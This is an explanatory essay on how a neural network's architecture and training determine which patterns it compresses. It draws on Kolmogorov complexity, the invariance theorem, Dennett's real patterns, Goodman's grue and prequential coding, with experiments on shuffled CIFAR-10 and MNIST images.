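# How a neural network's architecture determines which patterns it can compress

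## Compression, patterns and the networks compared

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training runs the network on examples and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The network's architecture is the fixed structure that determines how the weights act on the input. Engineers choose it before training, and two architectures can learn quite different things from the same examples, such as a set of photographs with shuffled pixels.

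The shuffle rearranges the pixels at random, but in the same way for every image. Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, applied it to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. A convolutional network, the type designed for images, classified 88.9% of unseen photographs correctly when trained on the originals, and 57.3% when trained and tested on the shuffled copies. A fully connected network, whose wiring takes no account of where a pixel lies, scored 59.3% both times, so shuffling erased the convolutional network's lead of almost thirty points and left it slightly behind. The convolutional network still learned a good deal from the shuffled images, since guessing would score 10%.

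The shuffle loses no information, because anyone who has the list can reverse it and recover every photograph exactly. The list is also short. For images of 32 by 32 pixels it takes about 8,800 bits, roughly a third of the size of one uncompressed image, and the same list works for the whole collection. Zhang and Louis (2025) ran a similar test on handwritten digits in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*. Under one shared shuffle, the error of a fully connected network stayed near 3%, while that of ResNet-50, a deep convolutional network, rose from 1.4–2.5% to 4.1–6.0%, depending on the training settings. As a control, they also shuffled the training and test images independently, which destroys the usable signal, and both networks' errors rose to between 44% and 50%, close to guessing.

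A common view holds that a pattern in data is real if it allows a shorter description of the data. The shuffled photographs are a problem for this view, because how much shorter the description gets seems to depend on who or what produces it. How far do the patterns a network extracts depend on its architecture? If they depend on it heavily, in what sense do they belong to the world?

### Prediction and code length

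Describing data briefly and predicting them well are the same task. Suppose a sender wants to report a series of coin tosses, and sender and receiver have agreed in advance on the probability of each outcome. An outcome of probability p then takes about −log₂ p bits to send, so more likely outcomes get shorter codes. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) uses this relation to connect learning with compression.

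Each outcome of a fair coin toss has probability 1/2 and takes one bit to encode, so a thousand tosses take a thousand bits. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, heads takes 0.152 bits and tails 3.32, for an average of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits a toss. A thousand tosses of this coin need only about 470 bits.

A single toss can't be encoded on its own in a fraction of a bit, so arithmetic coding encodes the whole series at once. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the probabilities, here nine tenths for heads and one tenth for tails. The first toss selects one of the two pieces, which is then divided in the same proportions for the second toss, and so on. The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities of all the outcomes. Specifying a number inside it takes about −log₂ of that width in bits, plus a bit or two. This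 logarithm equals the sum of −log₂ of each outcome's probability.

A code based on the wrong probabilities uses extra bits on average. Used on a fair coin, the code for the 90% coin averages 1.74 bits per toss, more than the 1 bit needed to write each result down directly. A code length therefore always depends on both the data and the predictor. Codes also imply probabilities. If no encoded message is the beginning of another, each has an implied probability of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) restates the standard result that these probabilities never add up to more than 1.

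Training a language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text, literally trains it to compress. The usual training procedure penalises the model by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) points out that the total penalty is also the length of the text when compressed by arithmetic coding with that model. This length doesn't include the space needed to store the model itself.

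### Kolmogorov complexity and the two-part description

All this requires known probabilities, but Kolmogorov complexity does not. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x in a fixed programming language. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates the idea with three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line loop can print it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and its shortest program is almost certainly little more than the sequence itself written out in full. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s but is otherwise random. A program can use this imbalance to compress the sequence to roughly 7,200 bits, according to the coin formula.

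Nearly all possible data resemble the second sequence, because short programs are scarce. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) state in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that at most a fraction 2^(1−k) of all n-bit strings have a complexity of n − k or less. At most one string in 512 can therefore be shortened by ten bits or more. Photographs, English text and most other data that people collect are very unusual strings.

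No program can compute K for every input, and K depends on the chosen language, though the invariance theorem limits that dependence to a constant. Even so, shuffling the photographs can change K only slightly. Adding the list and a few lines of code to any program that prints the original collection gives a program that prints the shuffled one, and the reverse holds too. The two complexities therefore differ by at most about 8,800 bits, plus those few lines, while the raw collection is about 1.5 billion bits. Because this difference is so small, the thirty points that the convolutional network loses are due to the network rather than to a change in the collection's complexity.

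Since nobody can compute K, practical methods restrict the language. The simplest method is the two-part description. The sender chooses a model H, transmits it in L(H) bits, and then transmits the data D, encoded with the model's help, in L(D|H) bits. The chosen H is the one that minimizes the total. If the model assigns probabilities, L(D|H) is −log₂ P(D|H), as with the coins. A model that is too simple leaves many errors to correct, and one that is too elaborate takes more bits to describe than it saves.

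Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*, uses the 16-bit string 0110111001101110 as an example. For convenience, he ignores the bits needed to encode the instruction "repeat" and counts one bit for each wrong digit, although a real receiver would also need the positions of the errors.

| Model | Cost of the model | Cost of the errors | Total |
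|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 eight times | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Repeat 01101111 twice | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Give the string verbatim | 16 | 0 | 16 |

Of the listed models, the second gives the shortest total description. But the string is 01101110 written twice, so a model missing from the list would take 8 bits to specify and leave no errors. A two-part description picks the best model only from the candidates someone has already chosen.

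### Dennett's criterion

In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) used compressibility as a test of what is real. He was asking whether beliefs exist, and he approached the question through an easier case. A program prints six frames of 900 dots each, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so the frame shows five black bars. Random noise corrupts some of the dots in each frame, from 1% in the cleanest to 50% in the noisiest.

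Sending a frame dot by dot, as a bit map, always takes 900 bits. The alternative is to describe the bars and then list the exceptions. If the noise level is the chance that a dot has the wrong colour, the coin formula gives the number of bits needed for the exceptions: about 73 at 1% noise, 420 at 10%, 730 at 25%, 820 at 33% and the full 900 at 50%. Describing the bars takes a few more bits, so for the noisiest frame this method needs slightly more bits than the bit map. Dennett concludes that the bars are a real pattern in the other five frames but that nothing remains to discern in the sixth, even though the same program printed it.

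Dennett's general criterion is that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data "more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone can concoct it". He requires the description to belong to a general system that can name every possible frame of 900 dots. This rules out naming the frames A to F and sending just the letter, which would be far shorter than describing the bars, because names in a general system need up to 900 bits.

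Dennett also saw that one observer may find a pattern in data where another can't. Suppose we cut the dots of a lightly spoiled frame into groups of four and write each group as a hexadecimal digit. Groups of four don't line up with bars ten dots wide, and a human reader could hardly tell the digits from random ones. He concludes that the pattern is still there, though we can't see it, and that creatures with other senses or interests might spot it at once. By that reasoning, the shuffled photographs keep their patterns too. Other philosophers have contested Dennett's conclusion, and it is slightly at odds with his remark a few pages earlier that a pattern is by definition a candidate for recognition.

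### How the networks process an input

All the networks compared here are built from units. Each unit multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A layer consists of many units side by side. The architectures differ in which numbers reach each unit and which units must share weights.

In a fully connected network, every unit receives every number from the previous layer, with a separate weight for each. An image enters as one long list of pixel values, and the architecture doesn't encode which pixels are next to each other. Shuffling the list in the same way for every image only changes which weight each pixel needs.

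A convolutional network instead applies small filters, often 3 by 3 pixels, at every position of the image. A filter of that size has 27 weights for a colour image, while a single fully connected unit needs 3,072 to cover a whole CIFAR-10 image. Because the weights are the same everywhere, a filter that learns to respond to edges in one corner also responds to them in the others. Later layers filter the output of earlier ones, so their units draw on wider regions of the image. *An Image is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches* (Nguyen, Assran and colleagues, 2024) lists the assumptions in this design as locality (neighbouring pixels are more related than distant ones), location equivariance (the same weights apply everywhere) and spatial hierarchy.

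A transformer first turns its input into tokens, each represented by a list of numbers. An attention layer updates each token using a weighted average of information from all the tokens. The network computes the weights from the tokens' content, so a distant token can count as much as a neighbour. A small fully connected network then processes each token separately. To represent order, the transformer adds extra numbers, called position embeddings, to each token.

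The tokens of a vision transformer are patches of the image, typically 16 by 16 pixels, which restores some locality because the 256 pixels of a patch enter the network together. When Nguyen and colleagues applied a fixed pixel shuffle before cutting the patches, accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand classes, fell from 82.8% to 57.6%. Removing the position embeddings from the same network lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. So a vision transformer is also sensitive to the shuffle, mainly because it divides its input into patches.

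Recurrent networks read a sequence one element at a time and carry a state, a list of numbers of fixed size. At each step the network computes a new state from the old state and the new element, and anything it will need later has to fit into that state. The LSTM, the classic type, adds learned gates that control what the state keeps and what it discards. State-space models such as Mamba also carry a fixed-size state, but their update is linear in the old state, so a computer can process all the steps of a training sequence in parallel. Transformers keep every earlier token available, but their computation grows as the square of the sequence length.

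Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, the units that the model reads and predicts. It usually does this by grouping characters that often occur side by side, so a common word may be a single token and a rare one several. The model never receives the letters inside a token separately.

Designers choose the architecture, the tokenizer and the training procedure, and training then determines the weights. Many different rules can fit the same training examples equally well, and the designers' choices make a learner systematically favour some of them. Researchers call this preference the learner's inductive bias. In Yang and colleagues' coding set-up, sender and receiver share the architecture, the starting weights and the optimizer (the rule for adjusting weights) before the first message, and none of these counts towards the message's length. Goldblum and colleagues,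 by contrast, count the architecture when they compress the labels of image collections with trained convolutional networks. Their total adds up the bits for the remaining errors, for the weights, and for the code that specifies the architecture and the decompressor.

They also trained convolutional networks on tables of data with no spatial structure, arranging each row as if it were an image. The networks still learned rules compact enough to guarantee much of their accuracy on new rows. This limits what can be concluded from the shuffled photographs, because the networks have a more general preference for simple rules as well as a bias towards local structure.

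## Why Kolmogorov complexity depends on the description language

A program that is the shortest for some data in one programming language may be far from the shortest in another. A language with a suitable built-in command can need a few bits where another needs thousands. The invariance theorem limits such differences. For any two universal programming languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every piece of data x,

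|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c.

A language is universal if programmers can write an interpreter in it for any other language, meaning a program that reads and runs the other language's programs. Python and Lisp are universal, and so is the universal Turing machine, the idealised computer that mathematicians usually have in mind. For any two universal languages A and B, the length of the shortest program that outputs a string x in A differs from the length in B by at most a constant. The constant depends on A and B but not on x.

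Müller gives a two-line version of the proof in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. The shortest B program for x has K_B(x) bits, and putting an interpreter for B, written in A, in front of it produces an A program that prints x. If the interpreter has a bits, then K_A(x) is at most K_B(x) + a. Similarly, an interpreter for A written in B, with b bits, shows that K_B(x) is at most K_A(x) + b. K_A(x) and K_B(x) therefore differ by at most c, the larger of a and b.

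*Turing Minimalism and the Emergence of Complexity* (2014) draws the usual conclusion that the constant c matters less as the string gets longer. This is true for a fixed pair of languages. For example, a constant of 10,000 bits is less than a thousandth of one percent of the 1.5 billion bits in the CIFAR-10 photographs. The short guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* goes further with what it calls Kolmogorov's Thesis, that no formal mechanism can yield an "essentially shorter code", where "essentially" allows for a constant difference in length.

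### When two descriptions change places

People usually want to know which of two things is simpler, and the answer can depend on the language. Suppose y is more complex than x in language A. Moving to language B could lower the complexity of y by as much as the constant c and raise that of x by the same amount, so y is guaranteed to remain more complex only if the gap in A is more than 2c.

If c is 10,000 bits, a modest size for an interpreter, and two hypotheses G and H take 400 and 900 bits in A, then by the theorem G could take up to 10,400 bits in B and H up to 10,900. G might take 1,500 bits in B and H only 200, which would reverse their order. The theorem guarantees the same order in B only if the gap in A is more than 20,000 bits, and the gap here is 500 bits.

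We can easily build a language that does reverse them. In this language, the program 0 prints H, and a 1 followed by any A program does what that program does in A. H now takes one bit and G takes 401. The interpreter for A in the new language is the single bit 1. An interpreter for the new language written in A has to contain H, so it needs about 900 bits and a few lines of code. A constant far below 10,000 is therefore enough for the reversal.

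Müller uses the same trick on a string of a million coin tosses. An ordinary machine almost certainly has no program for this string much shorter than a million bits. Müller's modified machine prints the string if its first input bit is 0, and runs the remaining input like the ordinary machine if that bit is 1. The modified machine is still universal, and the shortest program for every other string is only one bit longer. Any finite dataset could replace the coin tosses, including all of CIFAR-10.

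None of this contradicts the theorem, because an interpreter for the doctored machine must contain the dataset, which makes c larger. If we fix two languages and then let the data grow, c eventually becomes small relative to the data. But for any dataset fixed in advance, some universal language describes it in one bit. Anyone with a real dataset is in this situation, since the data are finite and the language has not been chosen. To guard against such short names, Dennett required a system that can name every possible frame, but the doctored machine meets that requirement too.

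Short programs are equally scarce in every description language, so changing the language changes only which few strings have one. But to judge whether a particular pattern is real, we need to know which strings those are.

### Solomonoff's prior and Goodman's grue

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff turned program length into a rule for prediction. If a universal machine is fed random bits, the chance that they begin with a given program of L bits is 2^(−L). The sum of these chances over all programs that print a given string is the string's prior probability, its probability before any evidence. Strings with short programs get most of the weight. A difference of c bits in program length becomes a factor of 2^c in probability, so an interpreter of 10,000 bits can change a prior by a factor of about 10^3010. In the example above, G is 2^500 times as probable as H under language A, while H is 2^400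 times as probable as G under the doctored language.

Evidence can overcome even odds like these. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and we compare that hypothesis with the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Each toss shortens the correct hypothesis's code by about 0.53 bits on average relative to the other's, so a handicap of 10,000 bits disappears after roughly 19,000 tosses. More generally, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, recall that the number of errors Solomonoff's method makes on any sequence a program can generate is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. Changing the machine adds only a constant to that bound. But they also point out that if the machine has no program shorter than m bits, the bound doesn't rule out an error on each of the first m predictions.

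Data can't decide between two hypotheses that agree on everything observed so far. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a famous example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is "grue" if someone examines it before some fixed future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. "Bleen" swaps the two colours. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" disagree about emeralds first examined after that date.

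Whether a colour's definition has to mention a date depends on the vocabulary used. English speakers need a date to define grue, which makes it seem artificial, but a person who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" would need one to define green, as grue if examined before the date and bleen if not. Each generalisation is therefore shorter in the vocabulary that already has a word for its colour.

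Suppose the definition of grue takes d bits. The grue hypothesis is then about d bits longer than the green one in English, and about d bits shorter in the other vocabulary. An interpreter between the vocabularies is little more than this definition, so its length c is also about d. The difference between the hypotheses is therefore within the 2c limit, and making c small doesn't solve Goodman's problem because the difference shrinks too.

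### Müller's search for a neutral machine

Most work simply picks a machine. *Law without law* (2017), which tries to derive physics from algorithmic probability, fixes an arbitrary universal machine and defines everything relative to it. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to avoid this arbitrary choice, starting from the idea that unnatural machines should be hard to imitate. His example is a machine doctored to contain the results of a million coin tosses. It can imitate an ordinary machine after reading a single 1, but the ordinary machine can imitate it only if the input supplies all those results.

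He imagined a random walk from machine to machine. At each step, the current machine reads one random bit, and whatever it would do with the rest of its input is treated as a new machine. The walk visits only universal machines, so if just one of the two possible bits leads to a universal machine, the walk takes that bit. If the walk eventually spent a fixed share of its time at each machine, those shares could serve as weights. Averaging complexity over all machines with these weights would give a measure that depends on no single machine, and doctored machines would count for little.

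The random walk between universal machines never settles into stable shares, because it has a substantial chance of moving along an endless series of machines and never coming back. Müller constructs such a series, M₁, M₂, M₃, …, in which the i-th machine reads i random bits. If all the bits are zeros, it turns into an ordinary machine, and otherwise it turns into the next machine in the series. The chance of leaving the series is 1/2 at the first machine, 1/4 at the second and 1/8 at the third. The chance of never leaving is therefore the product of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, which is about 0.29.

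A second argument explains the failure better. Applying any computable, one-to-one relabelling of strings, such as swapping all 0s and 1s, to the output of every machine leaves the set of universal machines unchanged, along with how they imitate one another. A weighting based only on imitation must then give a string and all its relabelled versions the same weight. There are infinitely many versions, so each would get zero. The walk does settle on certain smaller sets of machines, such as machines that all reset to one chosen machine when they read a chosen word. But somebody has to choose the machine and the word, and relabelling the outputs of such a set produces a different set that is equally justified.

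Müller describes relabelling as renaming the objects that the strings represent. Green and grue differ by such a renaming, and so do the original and shuffled photographs. We cannot identify the original pixel order from facts about which machines imitate which others.

He concludes that every attempt to remove the constants must fail. This goes somewhat beyond his theorems, which cover criteria based only on imitation. They would not apply to a criterion that also counted, say, the energy a physical computer uses. Its defender would still have to explain why a pattern that takes less energy to compute is more real.

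### How small the constant can be

A common practical reply is that nobody uses doctored machines, and that the constant between reasonable languages is hundreds or thousands of bits, which is small enough to be harmless.

Binary lambda calculus is the best evidence that Kolmogorov complexity depends on the description language. John Tromp designed this tiny programming language in 2004 to make Kolmogorov complexity concrete. In *Binary Lambda Calculus*, Tromp reports that an interpreter for the language, written in the language itself, takes 232 bits. A program that generates the prime numbers takes 167 bits. In a byte-based version of the language, an interpreter for Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal language with eight commands, takes 829 bits. The programmer justine (2022) wrote an interpreter for binary lambda calculus as a 383-byte (3,064-bit) program for ordinary Linux computers.

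Each of these numbers covers only one direction. The 2c argument needs an interpreter each way, and Tromp leaves the reverse one, an interpreter for binary lambda calculus written in Brainfuck, as an exercise. The Linux figure also excludes the processor and the operating system. An emulator for that processor, written in binary lambda calculus, would have to specify its instruction set. Larger languages need longer interpreters. One Lisp interpreter in binary lambda calculus takes 163,654 bits, although it has many features and a stripped-down one would be shorter. A short self-interpreter doesn't show that a language is natural, because a designer can reserve the prefix 0 for it, as Müller does in one of his constructions.

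Whether a constant of this size matters depends on the pattern. Describing a million tosses of the 90% coin efficiently saves some 530,000 bits, far more than the few thousand bits an interpreter might take. This objection doesn't threaten regularities that run through a large collection of photographs or texts either. It does threaten the patterns in Dennett's frames, because the frames are so small. Each has 900 dots, so two frames can hardly differ in complexity by more than about 900 bits. With a c of 829 bits, the theorem guarantees that two languages will rank the frames in the same order only if the gap is above 1,658 bits. At 25% noise, describing the bars saves less than 170 bits, and a language in which loops are slightly awkward to write could need that many extra bits to describe them.

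*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) states the invariance theorem and then says that 1001011100 is in an objective sense more random than 0101010101. The theorem doesn't support this comparison for strings as short as ten bits, although most readers will agree with it. In binary lambda calculus, any ten-bit string takes at most 14 bits, because a four-bit program copies its input to the output. Tromp's program for printing a string twice needs 66 bits on top of the string. The repetition in 0101010101 is probably too short to be worth exploiting in that language, so the two strings may well have the same complexity.

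### What counts as a reasonable language

A description language can be odd even if translating between it and a standard language adds only a small constant in both directions. Leike and Hutter show this with AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which weights every computable environment by its simplicity and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. For any computable policy, they construct a universal prior that gives nearly all its weight to a trap. The trap behaves like the agent's ordinary mixture of environments while the agent follows the policy, but after a single deviation it never gives any reward again. As long as the agent follows the policy, it observes nothing that would distinguish the trap from the ordinary mixture, so its belief in the trap doesn't weaken. It will deviate only once it expects almost no reward from following the policy.

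An agent with such a prior can do very badly. If the policy is to predict every third bit of a sequence correctly and the rest wrongly, the agent sticks to it and earns a third of the available reward, less than it would get by guessing. The paper concludes that no invariance theorem can hold for AIXI. Solomonoff's predictor doesn't have this problem because it sees the next bit regardless of what it predicted, while an agent never learns what would have happened if it had acted differently.

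The machines behind these priors are fairly similar to ordinary ones. If the agent gives up on the policy only when its expected reward falls below a thousandth of the maximum, programs for the good machine need about ten extra bits to run on the bad one. Running the bad machine's programs on the good one adds roughly the length of a self-interpreter plus a description of the policy and the threshold, which is also short for a policy like "do nothing". Leike and Hutter consider allowing only machines that have a short interpreter on a reference machine and on which the reference machine also has a short interpreter. They reject this because someone would still have to choose the reference machine.

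Their objection seems right, and it applies to the word "reasonable" generally. Python, Lisp and binary lambda calculus have fairly short interpreters for one another's basic operations partly because people designed them for similar purposes, so their closeness to each other doesn't show that they are close to a neutral standard. A language with "grue" as a basic word also has a short interpreter in English. People who call that language unreasonable may well be right, but they usually do so because they already think green is the better property to reason with, not because of program length.

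The same problem arises in linguistics, where researchers use the simplicity of meanings to explain why languages have words for some and not for others. *Cognitive Thermometers* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) reports results on 65,536 Boolean categories, which are all the ways to sort objects with four yes-or-no properties into members and non-members. A logical language with nine operators can express every category in at most eight symbols. With NAND ("not both") as the only operator, some categories need sixteen symbols, and with only OR and NOT, some need thirty-five.

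The invariance theorem doesn't apply to these logical languages. A universal language can define a missing operator once and reuse it, so the extra length is constant. A plain formula must contain the operator's full definition at each use, so the extra length grows with the formula. Networks are restricted languages too, and what one architecture needs to imitate another has to be worked out separately.

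Kolmogorov complexity does have an invariance theorem, but Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik argue that the theorem's constant "merely relocates the arbitrary choice" from the description language to the way the mind encodes objects. Their example is quantifiers, words such as "some" and "most". To measure a quantifier's complexity, a researcher must write its meaning as a string of bits, and different ways of doing so can rank the same quantifiers differently. A new encoding is technically a change of language, so it changes the complexity by at most the length of a program that translates between the two encodings. But for strings this short, that bound allows almost any reordering.

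They propose measuring simplicity by how quickly neural networks learn a meaning. In their data, LSTMs and transformers rank quantifiers in largely the same order, and they conjecture that all sufficiently general learners share such an order. They concede that the conjecture is false without restrictions, because different learners rank wholly unnatural sets of meanings differently. It can hold only for "sufficiently natural" sets, and they call identifying those sets the central problem of their programme.

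## How a network and its training define a code length

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik propose measuring simplicity by how quickly a network learns. This measure has an exact counterpart in prequential coding, where two parties use a network to send data while the network is still learning, so the total number of bits depends on how fast its predictions improve.

### Sending labels with a network in training

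Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, but only the sender has the labels. They agree in advance on an architecture, a training procedure and a random seed, which fixes the starting weights and every random choice during training. The untrained network gives each of the ten digits a probability of about 1/10, so the first label takes about 3.3 bits. The receiver decodes it, and both sides train their copies of the network on that labelled image. The copies stay identical because they share the seed. The sender then encodes the second label with the new probabilities, both sides train on the two labelled images, and so on to the last label. The receiver ends up with all the labels and the same trained network as the sender, without receiving any weights.

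If pᵢ stands for the network after training on the first i labelled examples, the prequential code length of N labels y, given the inputs x, is

L_preq = −log₂ p₀(y₁|x₁) − log₂ p₁(y₂|x₂) − … − log₂ p_{N−1}(y_N|x_N).

Each term in the code length is the network's loss on an example it has not yet trained on. Memorising old labels therefore shortens the code only if it helps the network predict new ones.

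Retraining after every label would take too long, so in practice the labels are encoded in blocks. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, retrained their MNIST networks after 8, 16, 32 and so on up to 32,768 labels, and encoded each block with the network trained on all the earlier ones. A network with eight convolutional layers reduced the code length of the 60,000 labels from 199 kilobits, the length without a model, to 4.10 kilobits, or about 0.07 bits per label. For the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10, the best network reduced it from 166 kilobits to 45.3.

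A message of 4.10 kilobits is only about 500 bytes. A program specifying the network and its training would probably be longer than that, and the protocol doesn't count it. The 4.10 kilobits is therefore the length in a language that has this network and this training procedure built in. We would have to add the length of the program to get an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the labels given the images. The compression is still real, since hardly any random set of labels could be shortened this much.

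Changing the network or its training changes the code. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, kept training one network and replayed old examples to it, instead of starting over for each block. With this and a few other changes to the training, they cut the code length to about 3.0 kilobits for the MNIST labels and about 32 kilobits for the CIFAR-10 labels, using similar convolutional networks. Shuffling the pixels of the CIFAR-10 photographs would almost certainly lengthen a convolutional network's code for their labels too.

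### The area above the final loss

Some of the bits in a prequential code are needed because even the fully trained network would make errors. The rest are needed because the network is still learning as it encodes the data. Suppose a network encodes 1,000 labels of two kinds, and its loss falls from 1 bit per label to 0.2 by the end of training. Then 200 bits of the code are due to errors that the fully trained network would still make.

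| Labels | Bits per label | Bits in total | Bits above the final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.0 | 100 | 80 |
| 101–200 | 0.6 | 60 | 40 |
| 201–400 | 0.3 | 60 | 20 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.2 | 120 | 0 |
| All | | 340 | 140 |

A receiver who already had the trained network would need only 200 bits for these labels, while one who starts with the untrained network needs 340 but ends up with the trained network too. The extra 140 bits are therefore an estimate of how many bits are needed to describe the trained network to someone who knows the architecture and the training procedure. On a graph of loss against the number of examples, they are the area between the curve and its final level. Another 1,000 labels would add 200 bits to the total and nothing to the area. A network that needed twice as many examples for each stage would have an area of 280 bits, so this measure counts slow learning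 as complexity. Finzi and colleagues base their measure of learnable structure, epiplexity, on the same area.

The answer depends on which examples set the final level. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses the trained network's average loss on new test examples. Yang and colleagues use its loss on the training labels, and call the resulting area the regret. Suppose the 1,000 labels are coin tosses and the network eventually memorises them. Sending them takes about 1,000 bits, since nothing predicts the next toss. New tosses also take at least a bit each on average, so the area is zero by the first method, or negative if memorising has made the network overconfident. The area is about 1,000 bits by the second method, because the network now reproduces its training labels almost perfectly. Both figures are correct in their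 way, because the weights hold 1,000 bits of information about the old labels, none of which helps predict new ones.

The area can also overstate the number of bits needed to describe a network, because a large network trained on very few examples often gives high probability to wrong answers. These early errors add to the area without describing anything in the final network. When Blier and Ollivier sent the CIFAR-10 labels with a deep convolutional network, the number of bits per label fell below that of plain guessing after 1,000 labels, but the running total stayed higher until 5,000. Switching to whichever of several models was best for each block reduced the final code length from 45.3 to 34.6 kilobits.

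### Codes for the weights

In a two-part code, the sender transmits the weights first and then the labels. The simplest version uses 32 bits per weight, so a network with a million weights takes 32 million bits, about 200 times the length of the uncompressed CIFAR-10 labels. Researchers have found much more compact ways to store trained networks, but Blier and Ollivier report that the weights of one compressed MNIST network still took over 400 kilobits, twice the length of the uncompressed labels.

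A shorter code requires deciding how precisely to state each weight and which combinations of weights get short codes. Since code lengths correspond to probabilities, this means choosing a prior over the weights. The variational code, an established method, starts from such a prior and learns how precisely to state each weight. On MNIST it took more than 22 kilobits, over five times the prequential length. Prequential coding needs no explicit prior because the starting weights and the training procedure serve as one, determining which networks can be reached from a few examples.

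Blier and Ollivier argued informally that a prequential code must contain a description of the trained network, since the receiver ends up with it. In October 2026 Yang and colleagues proved a theorem that states which description this is. Take the simplest case, in which training involves no randomness, so that the inputs and labels fix the final weights θ. Now keep the inputs, draw new labels repeatedly from the process that generated the originals, and train the network each time. Some weights will come up more often than others. If T(θ) is the probability of ending at θ, there is a code in which θ takes −log₂ T(θ) bits. The theorem says that, under one condition,

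average regret ≥ average of −log₂ T(θ) + D,

where D is never negative and measures how far the prequential predictions fall short of the true label probabilities. The regret is therefore an upper bound on the length of the weights in this code. If training does involve randomness, the bound applies only to the information that the weights carry about the labels.

The code behind T comes from the architecture, the training procedure and the source of the labels, so nobody has to design it. A different architecture has different weights and a different T. The theorem makes "the complexity of this network" a definite quantity, but that quantity still depends on the learner.

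It requires the trained network to give the actual labels at least as much probability as they have among all the labellings that would have led to the same weights. This condition fails if the network fits its data badly, and it can fail if the network memorises so thoroughly that its weights identify the labels. T is impossible to compute for a realistic network, so Yang and colleagues tested a consequence instead. Across 540 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the regret correlated at 0.92 with the generalization gap, the amount by which a network does worse on new images than on its training images. This correlation partly follows from the definitions, because both quantities are a loss on unseen images minus the training loss. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, three of 99 networks had a negative regret, which can't bound a description length. All three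 had failed to learn their training images properly.

### How the amount of data selects a pattern

A code length with one part for the model and one for the errors implies that the best pattern to use depends on how much data there is. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, make this precise. Say a pattern costs a network L bits to learn, and its predictions then cost e bits per example more than the best possible ones. The total for N examples is

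L + N × e,

leaving out the unavoidable cost of the labels, which is the same for every pattern. A network that compresses as well as possible uses the pattern with the lowest total. A simple pattern with cost L₁ and error e₁ gives way to a costlier but more accurate one, with L₂ and e₂, when the totals are equal, at N = (L₂ − L₁)/(e₁ − e₂).

For example, suppose a network needs 200 bits to encode a simple pattern and 2,000 bits to encode a better one, which saves 0.1 bits per example compared with the simple one. The network should switch to the better pattern at 1,800/0.1, or 18,000 examples. Now suppose a second architecture needs 1,500 bits for the simple pattern and only 700 for the better one. It uses the better pattern from the start, because that pattern takes fewer bits to encode and is more accurate. The two networks therefore learn different patterns from the same 5,000 examples,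 but the same pattern if they are trained on 50,000.

More data therefore reduces the dependence on architecture, and does so faster when the patterns differ more in accuracy. If the better pattern saved only 0.001 bits per example, the first network would need 1.8 million examples to switch to it. If the two patterns made identical predictions on all the available data, as green and grue do for the emeralds examined so far, no amount of such data would make either network switch.

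Marty and colleagues tested the formula on images of handwritten digits, which a network had to sort into those below 5 and the rest. In one group of images, the digits below 5 were green and the others red, and in the other group the colours were reversed. In the first version of the task, one group made up three quarters of the images, so colour alone gave the right answer 75% of the time. The digit's shape always gave the right answer but was harder to learn.

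In the second version, the groups were equally large, which made colour useless by itself, and 15% of the labels no longer matched the digit. Each image also had a watermark, a pattern of 32 black or white pixels along its right edge, drawn from a set of fifty for its group. A network that had memorised all hundred watermarks could identify an image's group and then predict the label from the colour without error.

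To predict the switches, the researchers estimated a code length for each pattern by training networks on data in which only one feature was informative and measuring the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. They then trained ordinary networks on different amounts of the full data and identified which feature each relied on by scrambling one feature at a time and recording the drop in accuracy. In the first version of the data, networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had more. In the second, they switched from shape to watermarks. The researchers also varied the reliability of the features and the number of watermarks, and the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all settings. The real networks switched gradually, whereas the formula predicts a sudden switch.

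These results show that the speed at which a network learns each pattern separately predicts which one it will use when both are present. They don't test this against an outside standard of simplicity, because the code lengths came from the learning curves of the same kind of network. Marty and colleagues note that code length depends on the learner, whose built-in knowledge can shorten the code for a pattern. But they trained only one architecture, a small fully connected network. The two architectures in the example above, and their code lengths of 200, 2,000, 1,500 and 700 bits, are illustrative.

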